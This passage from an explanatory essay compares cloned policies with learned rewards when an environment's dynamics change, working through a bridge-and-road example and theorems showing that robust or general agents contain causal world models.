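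Changed dynamics don't always hurt an invariant policy. When $p$ falls from 1 to 0.3, the cost of the bridge more than doubles, but the bridge is still the best route. Similarly, Sonar and colleagues trained a robot to hook a door handle, and hooking worked at every level of friction they tried.

### The wrong reward

The planner needs the right reward, but many rewards can fit the same demonstrations, a problem that *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls degeneracy.

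Suppose the learner knows that each step gives a reward of $-1$, but not whether the expert also gets a bonus $b$ for being on the bridge. The agent cannot stop on the bridge, so it collects the bonus once. A bonus of +10 fits the demonstrations at $p=1$, where the bridge has an expected return of $10-2=8$ and the road $-5$. At $p=0.1$ the bridge has an expected return of $10-11=-1$, still better than $-5$, so the planner goes to the bridge just as the clone does.

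In general, the planner takes the bridge when

$$b-\frac1p-1>-5,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{1}{4+b}.$$

With the true reward, $b=0$ and the planner switches at $p=1/4$. With $b=10$ it switches at $p=1/14$, so it makes the clone's mistake for any $p$ between 1/14 and 1/4. Below 1/14, for example at $p=0.05$, the planner takes the road even with the wrong reward.

One baseline in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* applies a cloned policy in a new environment, where its behavior may be "quite meaningless". Another plans in that environment with an arbitrary reward that fits the demonstrations.

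Success in a new environment doesn't prove that the reward is right, either. With a bonus of 0.5, the switch comes at 0.22, so the planner picks the correct route at both $p=1$ and $p=0.1$, and the error goes unnoticed. Similarly, in the experiments in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one variant of the algorithm performed about as well as the full version under the new dynamics but recovered the original reward noticeably less accurately.

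The planner also needs a model of the new environment. If the expert always takes the bridge, the demonstrations contain nothing about the road, so the planner needs a map, a simulator or practice to learn that the road takes five steps. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) proposes a condition for transferring rewards between two environments and remarks that transfer is hard without it. The condition limits how hard it is to learn in one environment about the states that matter in the other.

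### When the demonstrations differ in $p$

Now suppose the expert takes the bridge in a recorded environment with $p=0.3$ and the road in one with $p=0.2$. The expert's action given the position now differs between the two, so no policy based on position alone is invariant. A policy cloned from the pooled data would take the bridge half the time in both environments.

These demonstrations are better than the earlier ones for inferring the reward, because the variation that destroys the policy's invariance also identifies the reward. Taking the bridge at 0.3 implies that $b$ is above −0.67, and taking the road at 0.2 implies that it is below 1, so the bonus of +10 no longer fits.

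This is the intuition for the result in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward learned from demonstrations under two sufficiently different dynamics can transfer to any others. Earlier guarantees of this kind assumed full access to the expert's policy, whereas this paper also gives an algorithm that learns from a finite number of demonstrations. Villin and colleagues choose the dynamics under which the expert demonstrates next, within a fixed budget. At the fork, a sensible next choice would be $p=0.25$, because the expert's switch could still lie in the range around it. Their method assumes that the expert acts optimally under any dynamics they choose and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

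A cloned policy can also use these demonstrations if $p$ becomes one of its inputs. The expert's rule, as a function of the position and $p$, is the same in both environments, so conditional invariance holds again. The clone learns to take the bridge at $p = 0.3$ and the road at $p = 0.2$, but the demonstrations don't determine its choice in between. They don't determine the planner's choice there either, because bonuses between −0.67 and 1 put the switch somewhere between 0.3 and 0.2. At this fork, the learned reward gives no advantage over the clone.

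It does if something else changes. Suppose a flood lengthens the road to 9 steps, and the planner's model includes this. For every bonus that fits the demonstrations, the planner now switches routes at a $p$ between 0.11 and 0.14. At $p=0.15$ it therefore takes the bridge and needs 7.7 steps on average, while the clone takes the road and needs 9. We could also give the clone the road's length as an input, but it would learn to use it only from demonstrations in which the length varies, whereas the planner can compute the route for a length that nobody demonstrated.

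The reward loses this advantage if the goal changes. If the agent now has to collect a parcel from a shop on the road, it will still go over the bridge at $p=1$, whether it follows the old policy or plans with the old reward. But someone who knows about the parcel can add it to the reward by hand, which is usually easier than recording new demonstrations.

### When nobody tells the agent $p$

A windsock at the fork would make $p$ an ordinary input. Without one, the agent has to infer $p$ from its experience. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) treats a change of environment as an intervention on a causal model. The planner keeps beliefs about which environment it is in and about the current state.

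At the fork, suppose that $p$ is either 0.8 or 0.1, with equal probability. The first attempt then succeeds with probability 0.45, and trying once before taking the road costs

$$1+0.45\times1+0.55\times5=4.2,$$

which is better than taking the road immediately. If the attempt fails, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that $p$ is 0.8 to 18%. A second attempt before taking the road would cost 5.09 on average, slightly more than the road. The best plan is to try once and then give up, so the agent takes different actions at the same position. A policy that sees only the position cannot do this.

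Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove a general version. They consider two environments in which every near-optimal policy reaches some shared state with probability at least $\rho$, but where the best actions in that state differ. In each environment, the right actions are better than all others by at least $\varepsilon_{gap}$. If a single policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in both, the contents of its memory on reaching that state must differ between the environments by at least

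$$1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\rho\,\gamma^{t_1}\varepsilon_{gap}}-\frac{\varepsilon}{\rho\,\gamma^{t_2}\varepsilon_{gap}}.$$

The difference is a total variation distance, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The agent reaches the state at time $t_1$ in one environment and $t_2$ in the other.

At the fork, trying the bridge once takes 5.6 steps on average when $p=0.1$, 0.6 more than the road. At $p=0.8$ the bridge is better by 2.75 steps, so the smaller gap is 0.6. Every route passes the fork, so $\rho=1$. If we ignore discounting, a policy that is within 0.06 steps of the best in both environments must have memory distributions that differ by at least 0.8 between them. If its memory has the same distribution in both, it must take at least 0.3 steps more than the best policy in one of them. This applies to any agent that gets no information about the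 wind before reaching the fork.

The theorem conflicts with adversarial losses such as ICIL's, which train the encoder to discard information that reveals the environment. A good policy must keep that information when the dynamics differ in a way that changes the best action.

A cloned policy could also stop when it can no longer determine what to do. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies imitation when the dynamics may change arbitrarily. The learner receives demonstrations from the old environment and trajectories without expert labels from the new one, and may abstain instead of acting. The guarantees don't depend on the kind of change. If an attempt to enter the bridge never failed in the demonstrations, a first failure would be a reasonable moment to abstain and call a person. However, abstaining doesn't get the agent to the town, and it isn't safe where stopping is dangerous, such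 as in a fast lane.

### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that a policy that copes with enough changes like these contains the information in a model of the environment, regardless of its architecture and training.

Their agent makes one decision to maximize a known utility, and someone tells it how the environment has changed. Its regret is the utility it loses compared with the best policy for that environment. The theorems assume the following:

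- The decision does not influence the variables through which the environment affects the utility.
- Some change in the environment would change the best decision.
- The agent has low regret under every mixture of local interventions. A local intervention sets a variable to a fixed value, or transforms its value without looking at any other variable.

If the agent is optimal under all these changes, its decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the utility. This holds for all environments except finely tuned ones, which are rare. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, its decisions determine an approximate model whose error grows in proportion to the regret.

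The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its mind. To see how, suppose that a dispatcher picks a route once, and that the bridge is either open, at a cost of 2, or closed, at a cost of 12 because of the detour. The road costs 5. The bridge is worth choosing if it is open with a probability of at least 0.7. Now we tell the dispatcher that the authorities will close the bridge with probability $q$, whatever the weather, and we raise $q$ gradually. If the dispatcher switches to the road at $q=0.125$, we can work out how often the bridge is normally open:

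$$(1-0.125)\times o=0.7,\qquad o=0.8.$$

We can repeat the exercise after announcing that it will certainly rain, and the new switching point gives the probability that the bridge is open when it rains. The dispatcher never states either probability and may never have written one down. With a regret of up to half a step, the dispatcher could switch a little early or late, and our estimate of $o$ would lie between 75% and 86%.

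An invariant policy that takes the bridge at every $p$ is not a counterexample, because its regret is large when $p$ is low enough. A clone that receives $p$ as an input could have low regret for many values of $p$. To the extent that it does, its decisions encode facts about the bridge and the road, even though it has no separate model and never plans.

The theorem also limits what a method can learn from demonstrations. If a training method produces good policies for all these changes, its training data must be enough to identify the causal model. Richens and Everitt describe this as a hidden causal discovery problem in transfer learning. Recordings of an expert who always crosses the bridge at $p=1$ don't identify the model, so no method, including one that learns a reward, can turn them into a robust policy without outside knowledge or assumptions that happen to be correct.

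A policy that only has to handle some changes doesn't need the full causal model. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes would reveal less complete causal knowledge. A braking policy that only has to work across cars with different dashboards doesn't need to know about wet roads, so the theorem doesn't count against using invariance methods to handle spurious features.

The causal model is more reusable across environments than the reward in one respect. Richens and Everitt also prove that an agent with the true causal model can find optimal decisions for any utility that depends on the modeled variables, under any intervention in an even wider class. The reward alone doesn't determine a decision in a new environment.

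### Extensions to sequences and to many goals

The bridge falls outside Richens and Everitt's proof because the agent's action changes its position and therefore its costs, though they expected the result to extend to such cases. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves an extension to agents whose actions affect their environment, such as a robot moving through an industrial plant, and applies it to sequences of decisions with partial observations.

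Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goal instead. Their agent has to achieve sequences of up to $n$ sub-goals, with a success probability of at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Its policy then determines every transition probability $P$ with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

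If the agent can always return to the fork, $p$ is 0.1, and the agent is optimal for goals with up to 51 sub-goals, then the estimate of $p$ from its policy is off by at most 0.06. In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals, and its choice shows which one is more likely to succeed. Richens and colleagues also prove that the policy of an agent that only cares about the immediate next state need not contain any information about the transition probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result and shows that it also holds for less general agents, using only goals that combine two alternatives.

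A policy cloned from one expert on one task has one goal, usually in one set of dynamics, so these theorems don't imply that it has learned a model. Its good performance on the original task is no evidence that it has.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to test both an invariant cloned policy and a learned reward under the same change in dynamics. Ovinnikov and colleagues compared only learned rewards. Bica and colleagues tested cloned policies, but on tasks where only the spurious features changed.

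The nearest comparison uses plain cloning. In *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024), the learner has "shaky hands" and takes a random action 20% of the time. The clone could not recover when a random action led it away from the expert's path, while the inverse reinforcement learning agent returned to the path and earned more reward. Much of this advantage probably comes from practising with the random actions, which the clone did not do. The agent also learned its reward under the same dynamics, so the experiment doesn't test whether a reward learned in one environment works in another.

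A fair test would give both sides the same information about the new environment. In the bridge example, it would train on several values of $p$ and compare a clone that sees only the position, an invariant clone that also sees $p$, and a planner with a learned reward and the correct $p$. It would then change $p$ in one condition and the length of the road in another. By the calculations above, the invariant clone should match the planner when $p$ changes and do worse when the road length changes. With learned features and imperfect models, the planner's lead could shrink or disappear, since an error in its model of the road can hurt performance as much as the clone's lack of information about the road.
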